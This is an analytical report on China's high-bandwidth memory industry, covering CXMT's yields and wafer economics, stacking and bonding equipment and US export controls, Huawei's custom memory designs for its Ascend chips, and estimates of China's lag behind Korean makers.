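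Whether HBM can earn that much depends on the price CXMT could charge. At $15 per GB, an HBM wafer would bring in only about $4,000. But the Shenzhen broker's price for smuggled HBM3E in November 2026 works out to $167 per GB, and at that price the same wafer would bring in about $47,000. CXMT could not charge that much for slower memory sold in large volumes, but it would need less than half that price to match the revenue from a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The scarcity that the US ban has created in China may therefore make HBM worth producing even at a yield of about 25%.

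One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory. Chinese AI chip designers have shown they can pass on some of their higher memory costs. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive, according to Popa.

CXMT can also afford to lose money on HBM for a while. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Even if those 5,000 produced no usable chips, CXMT would give up $100 million a month at $20,000 a wafer, less than 2% of its recent revenue. If HBM used 30,000 wafers a month, as they expect by the end of 2026, about a tenth of revenue would be at risk.

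A larger shift to HBM would also affect existing customers, because CXMT's capacity is reportedly full through 2027 and it has signed long-term supply agreements with several big buyers. Some of them want both kinds of memory. Alibaba, which owns nearly 4% of CXMT, buys CXMT's server DRAM, and its T-Head unit is testing the HBM3E. Moving wafers to HBM would help Alibaba build AI chips but leave less memory for its servers.

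The Chinese government has a stronger interest in HBM than CXMT's other shareholders do. Wang and colleagues expect it to push the company to make more HBM than profit would justify. State investors own over 30% of CXMT, so officials could do this without a public order. They might still hesitate, because a shortage of ordinary DRAM would also hurt Chinese makers of phones, computers and servers.

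CXMT has a commercial reason to start producing HBM before its yields are good. Its engineers can learn the process only through production, and profits from the current DRAM shortage can pay for their failures. When DRAM prices fall, CXMT will give up less revenue by switching wafers to HBM, but it will also have less profit to spend on learning to make it.

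## China's capacity to stack and package memory

A processed DRAM wafer must go through many more steps to become HBM. Chinese companies can buy most of the machines for those steps from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Chinese toolmakers have begun to offer their own. US rules mainly restrict the equipment for making through-silicon vias (TSVs). CXMT and its partners therefore lack experience more than machines. They have to learn to cut, grind and join very thin dies without ruining many of them.

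### From wafer to package

Stacking memory dies starts with etching holes for the through-silicon vias (TSVs). The holes are usually 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, according to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025). Other machines line the holes and fill them with copper. If the holes vary in depth, some will not reach the far side of the die after thinning. If copper closes the top of a hole before the bottom has filled, it leaves a void that can break the connection. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron are the main toolmakers. AMEC, a Chinese company, advertises an etcher that can cut holes only 1 micrometre wide and several hundred micrometres deep. Zakaria concludes that China can probably supply its own TSV etchers, but acknowledges that the advertised figures may be exaggerated and that the machines may be slower than foreign ones.

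Next the factory glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds most of the silicon off the back. Without the carrier, a wafer 50 micrometres thick would bend or break. Grinding can leave fine cracks, and uneven glue produces dies of uneven thickness. A second etch then removes the last of the silicon covering the copper. If this etch stops too soon, some TSVs stay buried. Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu of Japan make the grinders, while EV Group of Austria and SUSS MicroTec of Germany make machines for temporary bonding.

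A saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies, and small nicks along the edges can later grow into cracks. A bonder then stacks the dies that passed testing. Thin dies tend to curl because metal and silicon shrink by different amounts as they cool, so some solder bumps may not touch the die below. South Korea's Hanmi is a major supplier of HBM bonders.

The maker fills the gaps between the dies with underfill, a material that supports the bumps and carries heat away. Trapped air bubbles weaken the stack and create hot spots. The maker then tests the stack at full speed. If a weak stack passes, the buyer can lose a whole accelerator, and Zakaria calls HBM failures the leading cause of AI chip failures.

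Finally, a packaging company mounts the stacks and the logic die on an interposer. On a 910C, a failure at this step can waste eight good stacks. Huawei plans to put more silicon in each package to make up for its older logic process. Epoch AI warns that this gives each package more chances to fail and makes each failure more expensive.

### Which tools the US restricts

Epoch AI lists the equipment used to stack and package memory and notes whether US export controls cover it. The list includes machines for hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly, without solder.

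| Step | Main foreign toolmakers | Controlled, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Lining and filling TSVs | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic, KLA | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
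| Hybrid bonding, wafer to wafer | EV Group | No |
| Hybrid bonding, die to wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) supports the first row. BIS requires a licence to send China a TSV etcher that removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, keeps depth variation across the wafer to 2% or less, and can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. A hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep just reaches that ratio, so the limit fits HBM well.

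The entry covers only machines that meet all three conditions. One that etched 5 micrometres a minute would fall outside it and take 10 minutes to cut a 50-micrometre hole, compared with about 7 minutes at the limit. A factory could make up the difference with 40% more machines. BIS chose the speed and uniformity limits because high-volume production depends on speed and uniformity, so the rule makes TSVs slower and more expensive to produce, but not impossible. The rule also controls the etchers that expose the buried copper after grinding, which Epoch AI does not list separately.

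The second row is harder to confirm. The new deposition entries that BIS describes in the Federal Register concern structures such as tungsten contacts, insulation between metal lines and DRAM capacitors. None is specifically for filling TSVs. Some TSV tools may fall under broader entries, including one for copper wiring. Others probably need a licence only because of the factory they are going to.

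For the same reason, an item marked "no" in the table may still need a licence. An American company that knows a factory makes HBM dies needs a licence to send it even an unlisted inspection tool. It is less clear whether this applies to a separate packaging plant, though BIS could argue that such a plant also produces advanced DRAM.

BIS lists some inspection tools, including those that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers. Its rules for them are looser than for TSV etchers, with no China-wide licence requirement. Much of the inspection in stacking involves bumps and cracks measured in micrometres, so it does not need such sensitive machines.

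Bonders are the largest gap in the controls. Zakaria and Epoch AI agree that US rules do not restrict the bonding equipment used for HBM. Sohail's July 2026 report that the controls had blocked CXMT's access to HBM tools is therefore hard to accept for the whole process, though it could be accurate for American etching and deposition machines. Washington would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Austria, Japan and South Korea to cut off bonders as well, or a rule that applied to factories in those countries.

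### Three ways to join the dies

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonding with non-conductive film. The bonder places each die on the stack with the film in between, then presses and heats the die until the solder melts and the film fills the gap. The pressure holds a curling die flat, but the bonder has to repeat the cycle for every layer.

SK Hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill. It places all the dies, then heats the whole stack once to melt all the solder bumps at the same time. It then fills the gaps with a liquid epoxy compound that hardens. This is faster, and the finished stack sheds heat better. But nothing presses the dies flat while the solder melts, so warping is a bigger problem. SK Hynix added a temporary bonding step to deal with this.

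CXMT planned to use SK Hynix's method for its HBM3, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. To do so, it must learn to control warping and obtain a suitable epoxy. SK Hynix developed its compound over several years with NAMICS, a Japanese company that supplies it exclusively. Zakaria mentions unconfirmed Chinese reports that CXMT buys from a domestic company, Huahai Chengke, and expects the two to need years of joint work to reach a high yield. Export controls do not cause this delay.

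Hybrid bonding leaves no gap between the chips, so the stack is thinner and its connections can be much closer together. But the surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean. Polishing can wear the copper pads slightly hollow, a fault called dishing, so that they may not meet. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that process problems and cost may delay hybrid bonding beyond HBM5, the generation in which the industry had expected to introduce it.

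TrendForce reported in April 2026 that SK Hynix had validated a 12-high hybrid-bonded stack and was working to raise the yield. But SK Hynix was still developing mass reflow, and TrendForce expected it to keep that method even for 16-high HBM4 (*SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High*, 2026). CXMT therefore does not need hybrid bonding to make HBM3E.

China has unusual experience with hybrid bonding. YMTC has used it to mass-produce flash memory for about four years, bonding one whole wafer of memory cells to one wafer of control circuits. By January 2024, the company had disclosed 119 patents on the technique, compared with 83 for Samsung, according to TrendForce.

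That experience is of limited use for HBM because bonding whole wafers stacks bad dies along with good ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 81% of two-die stacks work (0.9²), but only 43% of eight-die stacks do (0.9⁸). At the 35% die yield that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's HBM3, only about one eight-die stack in 4,400 would work without repairs. HBM makers avoid this by stacking individually tested dies, which requires a different kind of bonder and much more handling. Flash also tolerates defects better than DRAM and runs cooler than memory beside an AI processor.

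### Who does the work in China

CXMT is building its own stacking capacity. Chiang and Chen reported that it planned to open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2025.

The other main candidate is XMC (Wuhan Xinxin), a chip manufacturer that YMTC controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, XMC began an HBM packaging project around 2024, using YMTC's hybrid bonding technology, and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote ten times as many, 30,000 a month, to HBM by the end of 2026. If the 3,000 are DRAM wafers and XMC matched the yields modelled for CXMT, XMC could make about 53,000 8-high stacks a month. But XMC was still developing its TSV process and had no DRAM dies of its own.

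XMC also faces stricter US controls than CXMT. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* lists it among the 16 entities with a footnote 5 designation, a type of Entity Listing that also restricts many foreign-made tools. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* shows that the designation covers most of the equipment categories on the US control list. It doesn't cover TSV etchers, but BIS already restricts those for all of China. The Netherlands and Japan are exempt, so XMC can still buy many machines shipped from there.

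A partnership could combine XMC's bonding skills with CXMT's dies. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* relays a DigiTimes report that YMTC was exploring such a partnership while also preparing to make its own DRAM. YMTC has no experience making DRAM, as Notebookcheck points out, so CXMT would be the quicker source of dies.

China also has a large packaging industry. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for other companies for decades, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's strengths. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, specialises in advanced packaging. These companies may contribute more by mounting finished stacks beside processors than by making the stacks. In 2026, JCET showed an HBM3E packaging design with 960 GB/s of bandwidth per stack, about a fifth below typical HBM3E. Mujtaba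 reports that JCET could not manufacture the design itself and would have to outsource production.

### Chinese tools and foreign orders

Beijing toolmaker Naura sells etching, deposition and cleaning machines adapted for HBM. It also unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Maxwell has developed one too. Hwatsing makes polishing machines that prepare surfaces for bonding. U-Precision offers HBM packaging equipment, but it is unclear what kind. Tom's Hardware found no indication of how close the new assembly tools were to high-volume use, or whether CXMT had approved Naura's machines for mass production.

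According to *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026), China's largest toolmakers were still buying their way into the field in October 2026. This suggests that they had money and customers but lacked some of the technology.

YMTC's experience suggests how the switch to Chinese tools might go. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reports that the company's newest flash chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields that year. YMTC still bought more than half the tools for its next factory from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. CXMT's HBM yields are already poor, so it has good reason to use foreign bonders while it can and bring in Chinese ones gradually.

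Chinese companies are buying foreign packaging equipment. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of machines that hybrid-bond dies to wafers. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Besi's total orders that quarter reached a record €250 million, more than double those of a year earlier, and its orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled in early 2026.

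These figures are weak evidence of an HBM build-up. Besi also sells machines for ordinary chip packaging, and its order totals include customers outside China. CXMT's mass reflow process does not use hybrid bonders. Some of the demand may come from Huawei's plans to stack logic dies and, later, to bond memory directly to them. Chinese buyers may also be stocking up in case the US or its allies restrict bonders, as they did with HBM in 2024.

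Ordinary HBM bonders may become scarce for everyone. Hanmi has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*). Chinese buyers would then have to compete with SK Hynix and Micron, but they may not need many machines. If CXMT used 30,000 wafers a month for HBM and 35% of the dies worked, it would have about 6.1 million good dies to stack a month, or 2.3 a second. If each die took ten seconds to place, 24 bonders running continuously could place them all, or about 40 running 60% of the time.

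### Whether stacking or the DRAM die is the harder limit

In Wang and colleagues' model of CXMT's HBM3, 70% of stacks survive assembly. If the 20% to 30% yield that Reuters reported for HBM3E refers to stacking alone, about 25% survive. The table shows how much CXMT would gain from better dies or better stacking in each case. The improved die yield of 69% is based on the defect rate of CXMT's DDR5.

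| Change | Working stacks per wafer if 70% survive stacking | Working stacks per wafer if 25% survive stacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 |
| Die yield rises from 35% to 69% | 35 | 13 |
| Stacking yield rises to 90% | 23 | 23 |

In the first case, better dies would nearly double output, while better stacking would raise it by only about a quarter. In the second, stacking is the bigger problem. Tom's Hardware says stacking could limit supply even if CXMT makes suitable dies, especially if it uses new Chinese machines without good inspection tools. Public information does not show which case is closer to the truth.

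Over several years, however, the DRAM die will probably limit CXMT more than stacking will. CXMT can improve its stacking with practice, a better epoxy and machines it can still buy. Denser and faster dies require equipment that the US and its allies restrict much more tightly. AI Frontiers reports that CXMT relies on stockpiled lithography machines from ASML. Zakaria expects bonding to slow CXMT's HBM3 but not to block later generations. He thinks the lack of EUV lithography will hold back its DRAM around HBM4E, and that CXMT will also struggle to get the advanced logic base dies used in the best HBM4.

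CXMT will have to keep improving its stacking to hold its yield steady as stacks get taller. If losses per die stayed the same, a 70% yield at 8-high would fall to 59% at 12-high and 49% at 16-high.

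## Huawei's own memory designs

On 18 September 2025, before CXMT had started mass-producing HBM3, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told customers in Shanghai that the company's next AI chips would use HBM of its own design. In the speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), he named two kinds. HiBL 1.0 was a low-cost memory for the Ascend 950PR, a chip for prefill and for recommending products and videos. HiZQ 2.0 was a faster memory for the 950DT, which handles decode and training. The two chips have the same computing die and differ mainly in their memory.

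Xu gave no figures for HiBL, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* does. The 960DT figures below are from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the 970's bandwidth is from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth per GB of capacity (GB/s) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Korean HBM2E | 128 | 3.2 | 25 | On sale by 2025 |
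| 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 | 1.6 | 12.5 | Early 2026 |
| 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 28 | Planned for late 2026 |
| 960DT | Not named | 288 | 9.6 | 33 | Planned for early 2027 |
| 970 | Not named | – | 14.4 | – | Planned for late 2028 |

Lockwood's technical notes, *Ascend 910*, question where the 288 GB figure came from. Xu's speech supports the figure, since Xu promised that the 960 would have twice the memory of the 950 and that a system of 15,488 960s would hold 4,460 TB, or 288 GB per chip. The source of the bandwidth figure is less clear, because doubling the 950DT's bandwidth would give only 8 TB/s.

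Huawei launched the first product, the 950PR, in March 2026 on a card called the Atlas 350, with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Both figures are exactly one eighth lower than Huawei had announced. Huawei may have switched off one of eight memory modules, which would let it sell chips that have one faulty module.

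### What "self-developed" can mean

Huawei does not make DRAM in volume, so another company must supply at least the memory dies for its HBM. This dependence means Huawei lacks full control over its most critical memory components, although a Chinese commentary that TrendForce quoted at the launch said HiBL gave it that control. Huawei has not said where or how its HBM is made, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

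Huawei could contribute most by designing the base die, which is a logic chip, because logic design is its main strength in semiconductors. Nvidia is similarly designing its own base dies while still buying memory from the established makers. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that these dies will give 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E. Huawei would still need a foundry to make the base die, and SMIC, which is expected to make most of the 950's processors, is an obvious candidate.

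CXMT is the obvious source for the memory dies, since Jinhua makes only small batches of ordinary DRAM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's much smaller output, but neither figure comes from a known contract. CXMT or XMC could do the stacking, and one of China's large packaging companies could mount the stacks beside the processor.

HiZQ could also be a brand name for memory from several sources, including Korean stacks. The 950DT's specifications are compatible with this. Epoch AI says the chip's 96 GB version holds four 24 GB stacks. If the 144 GB version also holds four, each must be 36 GB, the size of a 12-high HBM3E stack. Huawei lists both versions at 4 TB/s, which is consistent with taller stacks, since extra layers add capacity but no data pins. Each stack would have to deliver 1 TB/s, more than standard HBM3 can deliver and less than HBM3E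 usually provides.

The 960DT's figures match standard HBM3E even more closely:

8 stacks × 36 GB = 288 GB

8 stacks × 1.2 TB/s = 9.6 TB/s

The match is consistent with the report, relayed by Stan, that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, though it does not identify the maker. If customers have to find that memory themselves, the chip must accept standard stacks, so any HiZQ memory on it would have to use the same interface.

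Epoch AI infers from the 970's planned memory bandwidth of 14.4 TB/s that Huawei expects its suppliers to have memory between HBM3E and HBM4 in speed by the end of 2028. That would be right if the chip used eight stacks, since each would need to supply 1.8 TB/s. But twelve HBM3E stacks at 1.2 TB/s each would also reach 14.4 TB/s, in a larger package, so Huawei could meet its roadmap without faster memory if it could get enough HBM3E.

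### The evidence that HiBL is not HBM

Huawei calls HiBL a type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the LPDDR in phones. An unverified photograph of the 950PR shows two computing dies with what look like memory modules above and below them. The modules seem too far from the dies to be HBM.

The published figures give some reason to doubt that HiBL is real HBM. It supplies 12.5 GB/s per gigabyte of capacity, compared with at least 25 GB/s for an 8-high HBM2E stack and about 17 GB/s for even a slow 12-high one. Huawei could run real HBM slowly, but that would waste the expensive stacking.

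CXMT would also not have been able to supply enough HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would need six million stacks at eight 16 GB stacks each. At the yields that Wang and colleagues model, the 5,000 wafers a month CXMT was using for HBM at the end of 2025 would make only about 1.1 million stacks a year. However, CXMT was already producing LPDDR in large quantities.

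Ordinary LPDDR would need a very wide interface to reach the required 1.6 TB/s. LPDDR5X commonly runs at about 8.5 gigabits per second per pin, so it would take about 1,500 data pins, spread over many packages. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei. If Huawei planned to buy from only one supplier, it had less reason to follow an industry standard. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 graphics card reaches the same 1.6 TB/s with GDDR7 instead of HBM.

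A teardown would probably settle the question, because HBM's stacked dies and TSVs are easy to recognise in cross-section. As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the 950PR.

### Cheap memory for prefill

Xu's argument for HiBL was that customers should not have to pay for fast memory that prefill cannot use. The roofline model shows how little bandwidth is enough. The 950PR and 950DT can both perform 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Dividing by bandwidth gives the operations per byte that keep each chip busy:

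950PR: 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.6 trillion = 1,250 operations per byte

950DT: 2,000 trillion ÷ 4 trillion = 500 operations per byte

With 4-bit weights, each byte of weights allows four operations per token, so a 950PR needs a prompt of about 310 tokens to reach the limit of its computing power, and a 950DT needs 125. On a 2,000-token prompt, both chips would run at that limit, and the 950DT's faster memory would make no difference.

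Many large models need longer prompts than this because they use a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the model. If each expert handles one token in 32, the 950PR needs about 10,000 tokens to use each weight often enough. Operators can reach that number by processing several prompts together.

In decode, the 950PR is half as fast as the 910C. Bandwidth per gigabyte is the number of times a chip can read its entire memory each second, which is 12.5 for the 950PR and 25 for the 910C. If weights and caches filled the memory and the chip had to read all of them for every token, those would be the maximum tokens per second for each user.

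Huawei's comparison with Nvidia's H20 hides this weakness. TrendForce reports Huawei's claim that the Atlas 350 has about 2.8 times the H20's computing power. But its memory has only 35% of the H20's bandwidth. Llama 3 70B, stored in 4-bit form, has 35 GB of weights, so the maximum decode speeds for one user are:

Atlas 350: 1,400 ÷ 35 = 40 tokens per second

Nvidia H20: 4,000 ÷ 35 = 114 tokens per second

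A company can avoid this loss by running prefill on 950PRs and decode on 950DTs, but it must then send each user's cache from one chip to the other. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up 42.9 GB at 128,000 tokens. The 950's chip-to-chip link carries about 1 TB/s in each direction, by Epoch AI's reading of Huawei's figures, so the transfer would take about 43 milliseconds, compared with at least nine seconds to process the prompt on one 950PR. Balancing the two kinds of chip is a bigger problem, since a company with many 950PRs and few 950DTs can process prompts quickly but must still wait for answers.

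Prices suggest how much Chinese customers value the faster memory. In September 2026, a 950PR card cost more than 80,000 yuan and a 950DT card more than 250,000, according to TrendForce. The difference is about $25,000, or roughly $175 for each of the 950DT's 144 GB, close to the $167 per GB implied by the Shenzhen broker's price for smuggled HBM3E. The match may be a coincidence, because the difference also includes any extra profit Huawei makes on its best chip. But the 950DT's price of about $37,000 is nearly twice what Epoch AI assumed, and is high enough to cover $16,000 of smuggled memory in the 96 GB version.

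### A stack with 4,096 data pins

Huawei is also working on a stack that departs much further from the standard. The draft programme of the 2027 International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip design conference, includes a paper from Huawei's Shenzhen team. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) reports that the team will present it in San Francisco on 16 February. The paper's title describes a custom HBM with 64 channels, 4,096 data pins, built-in memory controllers and five layers of wafers joined by hybrid bonding. A channel is a section of the memory that the processor can address independently. Huawei's design has twice as many channels and pins as HBM4, which has 32 and 2,048, as すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) points out.

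Samsung is making each pin faster instead. At the same conference, it will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits per second per pin, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The table shows how fast Huawei's pins would have to run to match other stacks, assuming Samsung keeps HBM4's 2,048 pins.

| Stack to match | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Its pin speed (gigabits per second) | Speed needed with 4,096 pins |
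|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 819 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| HBM3E | about 1,200 | 9.2–9.8 | about 2.4 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Samsung's HBM4E | 4,352 | 17 | 8.5 |

Huawei could therefore match HBM3E with pins no faster than those of HBM2. At 9.6 gigabits per second, a circuit has about 104 trillionths of a second to send each bit. At 2.4 gigabits per second, it has four times as long. The extra time helps a maker whose transistors are slower or vary more from die to die, because dies that fail at HBM3E speed might work at the lower speed. Much of CXMT's expected loss on HBM dies comes from speed requirements like these, so a slower interface could raise its yield without better lithography.

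A wide interface does not make the memory cells faster, so to supply 4,096 pins with data, the stack has to read from more cells at once, which takes extra circuitry and produces heat. It also needs many more connections between layers, which hybrid bonding can provide. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* reports that Huawei's process for stacking logic needs copper pads less than 2 micrometres apart. At a spacing of 2 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 250,000 pads.

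Getting the data to the processor may be harder. If all 4,096 data lines leave the stack, the interposer has to carry twice as many as for HBM4. But Huawei has put the memory controllers in the stack instead of on the processor, where they normally sit. The 4,096 lines may therefore run only between the memory layers and the controllers, with a narrower, faster link to the processor. The title fits either arrangement.

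### From a paper to a product

ISSCC papers usually report measurements from real chips, so Huawei has probably had some working samples made. A few samples are enough for a paper, but producing an AI chip in volume takes hundreds of thousands of stacks at a reasonable cost. The title gives no yield, pin speed or capacity, and does not name the company that made the DRAM.

Because Huawei is bonding whole wafers, it cannot leave out the bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of five-layer stacks will work before any bonding losses. If 80% work, the figure is 33%. Huawei gained some experience from bonding two layers of logic in its 2026 phone processor, but bonding five layers creates more chances for failure.

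Moving hybrid bonding from a validated stack to production can take a long time. SK Hynix has validated such a stack but does not plan to use the technique until HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026). Huawei has more reason to hurry, because SK Hynix can keep selling stacks made without hybrid bonding.

Chinese investors have connected the paper with Huawei's next products. 中财网 (2026), citing unnamed brokerage research in *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座*, presents the new stack and the 960DT as parts of the same breakthrough. 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, says it is unclear whether the design is directly linked to the Ascend memory plans. A link to the 960DT is unlikely, because that chip is due within weeks of the conference and, if it takes Korean HBM3E, must have an interface for stacks with 1,024 pins.

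The 970 is a more plausible candidate, but low capacity could be an obstacle. If one of the five layers holds the controllers and the other four are 2 GB DRAM dies, each stack holds only 8 GB. At that capacity, seven stacks, each matching HBM4's bandwidth, would supply nearly all of the 970's 14.4 TB/s but hold 56 GB, less than a fifth of the memory planned for the 960DT. A similar wafer-bonded design from Intel and the Japanese company SAIMEMORY has the same problem. TrendForce cites an estimate that one of its 10 GB modules would deliver about 5.3 TB/s but take up 171 mm², more than an HBM3E stack.

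## How far Chinese memory is behind Korean memory

Published estimates put Chinese HBM two to four years behind South Korea's, or one to two generations. The estimates differ mainly because analysts measure different things. CXMT reportedly started making HBM3E about two years and eight months after SK Hynix did. But its HBM3E seems to perform more like HBM3, which SK Hynix was making nearly four and a half years earlier. China is even further behind in how much HBM it produces.

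### When each maker reached volume production

The table dates each generation from when a maker began mass-producing it for customers. Using the date of first samples would make CXMT look closer to the Korean makers than it is, because it delivered HBM3 samples in 2025 but apparently never mass-produced HBM3.

| Product | SK Hynix | Samsung | CXMT | CXMT's lag behind SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
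| HBM3 | June 2022 | About the end of 2023 | Not yet | Over 4 years |
| HBM3E, 8-high | March 2024 | 2024 | November 2026, reportedly | 2 years 8 months |
| HBM3E, 12-high | Later in 2024 | After SK Hynix | Not yet | About 2 years or more |
| HBM4 | By September 2026 | By July 2026 | Not yet | – |

The SK hynix dates are the firmest. SK hynix (2022) announced mass production of HBM3 for Nvidia's H100, and SK hynix (2024) said it would supply HBM3E to a customer from late March. That first HBM3E was presumably 8-high, since Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X* reports separately that 12-high production had started. Samsung had not begun making 12-high HBM3E by then.

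Samsung's HBM3 date is an inference from two sources. According to TechPowerUp's *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*, SK Hynix was still the only company mass-producing HBM3 when TrendForce surveyed the market that year. TechInsights' *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X Memory Floorplan Analysis* then found Samsung's HBM3 in an AMD accelerator released at the end of 2023. Samsung was therefore about a year and a half behind SK Hynix, so CXMT's lag also depends on which of the two Korean companies is used for comparison.

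CXMT's date comes from a note that Morgan Stanley published on 5 December 2026, reported in *중 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). The report gives no production volume. "Mass production" may mean the limited production that Reuters' sources predicted in October, which would fit Downing's finding that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. It is also unclear whether CXMT had begun shipping finished stacks or was only processing wafers. If it was only processing wafers, the first volume shipments would come in 2027, about three years after SK Hynix's.

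The table leaves out HBM2 because the 2024 report of mass production conflicts with other reports, relayed by TrendForce, that CXMT was still sending samples to customers and expected low-volume production by mid-2025.

### Why the estimates differ

The two-year estimate measures the lag in making the same generation of memory, HBM3E. Chen reports in *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* that CXMT might start mass production in 2026, two calendar years after SK Hynix. The Chinese technology site Kuaikeji also puts the lag at about two years, but says Chinese HBM3E is behind in yield and technology too.

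In October 2025, DIGITIMES estimated the gap at three to four years, based on a schedule that CXMT has not kept to. CXMT had planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK Hynix, and to finish developing HBM3E in 2027. SK Hynix had announced its own HBM3E development in August 2023.

Other estimates of the gap are in generations. Reuters puts CXMT at least one generation behind in commercial production, because Samsung was already expanding its HBM4 sales in July 2026. Epoch AI says Chinese HBM is two generations behind the frontier. It doesn't explain how it counts, but two is right if CXMT's memory is equivalent to HBM3, the frontier is HBM4, and HBM3E counts as a generation between them.

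These estimates are closer than they look. SK Hynix took 21 months to get from HBM3 to HBM3E, and the industry reached HBM4 about two years after that, so a generation lasts roughly two years. Analysts who accept CXMT's product as HBM3E estimate a gap of about two years, or one generation, while those who consider it HBM3 estimate about four years, or two generations. The longer estimate is more useful for a chip designer who needs bandwidth, if Reuters' source was right about CXMT's test results.

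### Speed, density and stack height

If the source meant bandwidth, "closer to HBM3" implies that CXMT's stack is slower than about 1,000 GB/s, the midpoint between SK Hynix's HBM3 at 819 GB/s and its HBM3E at 1,180 GB/s (Shilov, 2024, *SK Hynix Starts Mass Production of HBM3E*). The table assumes that CXMT's stack only matches HBM3.

| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | CXMT's bandwidth as a share |
|---|---|---|
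| SK Hynix HBM3 | 819 | 100% |
| SK Hynix HBM3E | 1,180 | 69% |
| HBM4 at the standard speed | 2,048 | 40% |
| Samsung HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin | about 3,000 | 27% |

CXMT could narrow this gap without faster memory cells. Wang and colleagues expect it to work with Huawei to make custom HBM that does not follow JEDEC's standards, and they think this will close the bandwidth gap. Huawei's design with 4,096 data pins shows how that might work, but nobody has shown that CXMT can manufacture such a stack in volume.

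Storage density is harder to compare because no public teardown covers a CXMT HBM die, but the manufacturing process is a rough proxy for it. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* found that SK Hynix made the HBM3 in an Nvidia processor on its 1z process. CXMT's G4 process is in the same class, and CXMT was making most of its DRAM on G4 in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix used 1z for HBM3.

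HBM3E dies normally hold 24 gigabits instead of 16. On a die of about 110 square millimetres, that means raising the density from 0.15 to 0.22 gigabits per square millimetre. CXMT could use its newer G5 process, make the die larger or put less memory in each stack. With 16-gigabit dies, an 8-high HBM3E stack would hold only 16 GB. CXMT has not said which option it chose.

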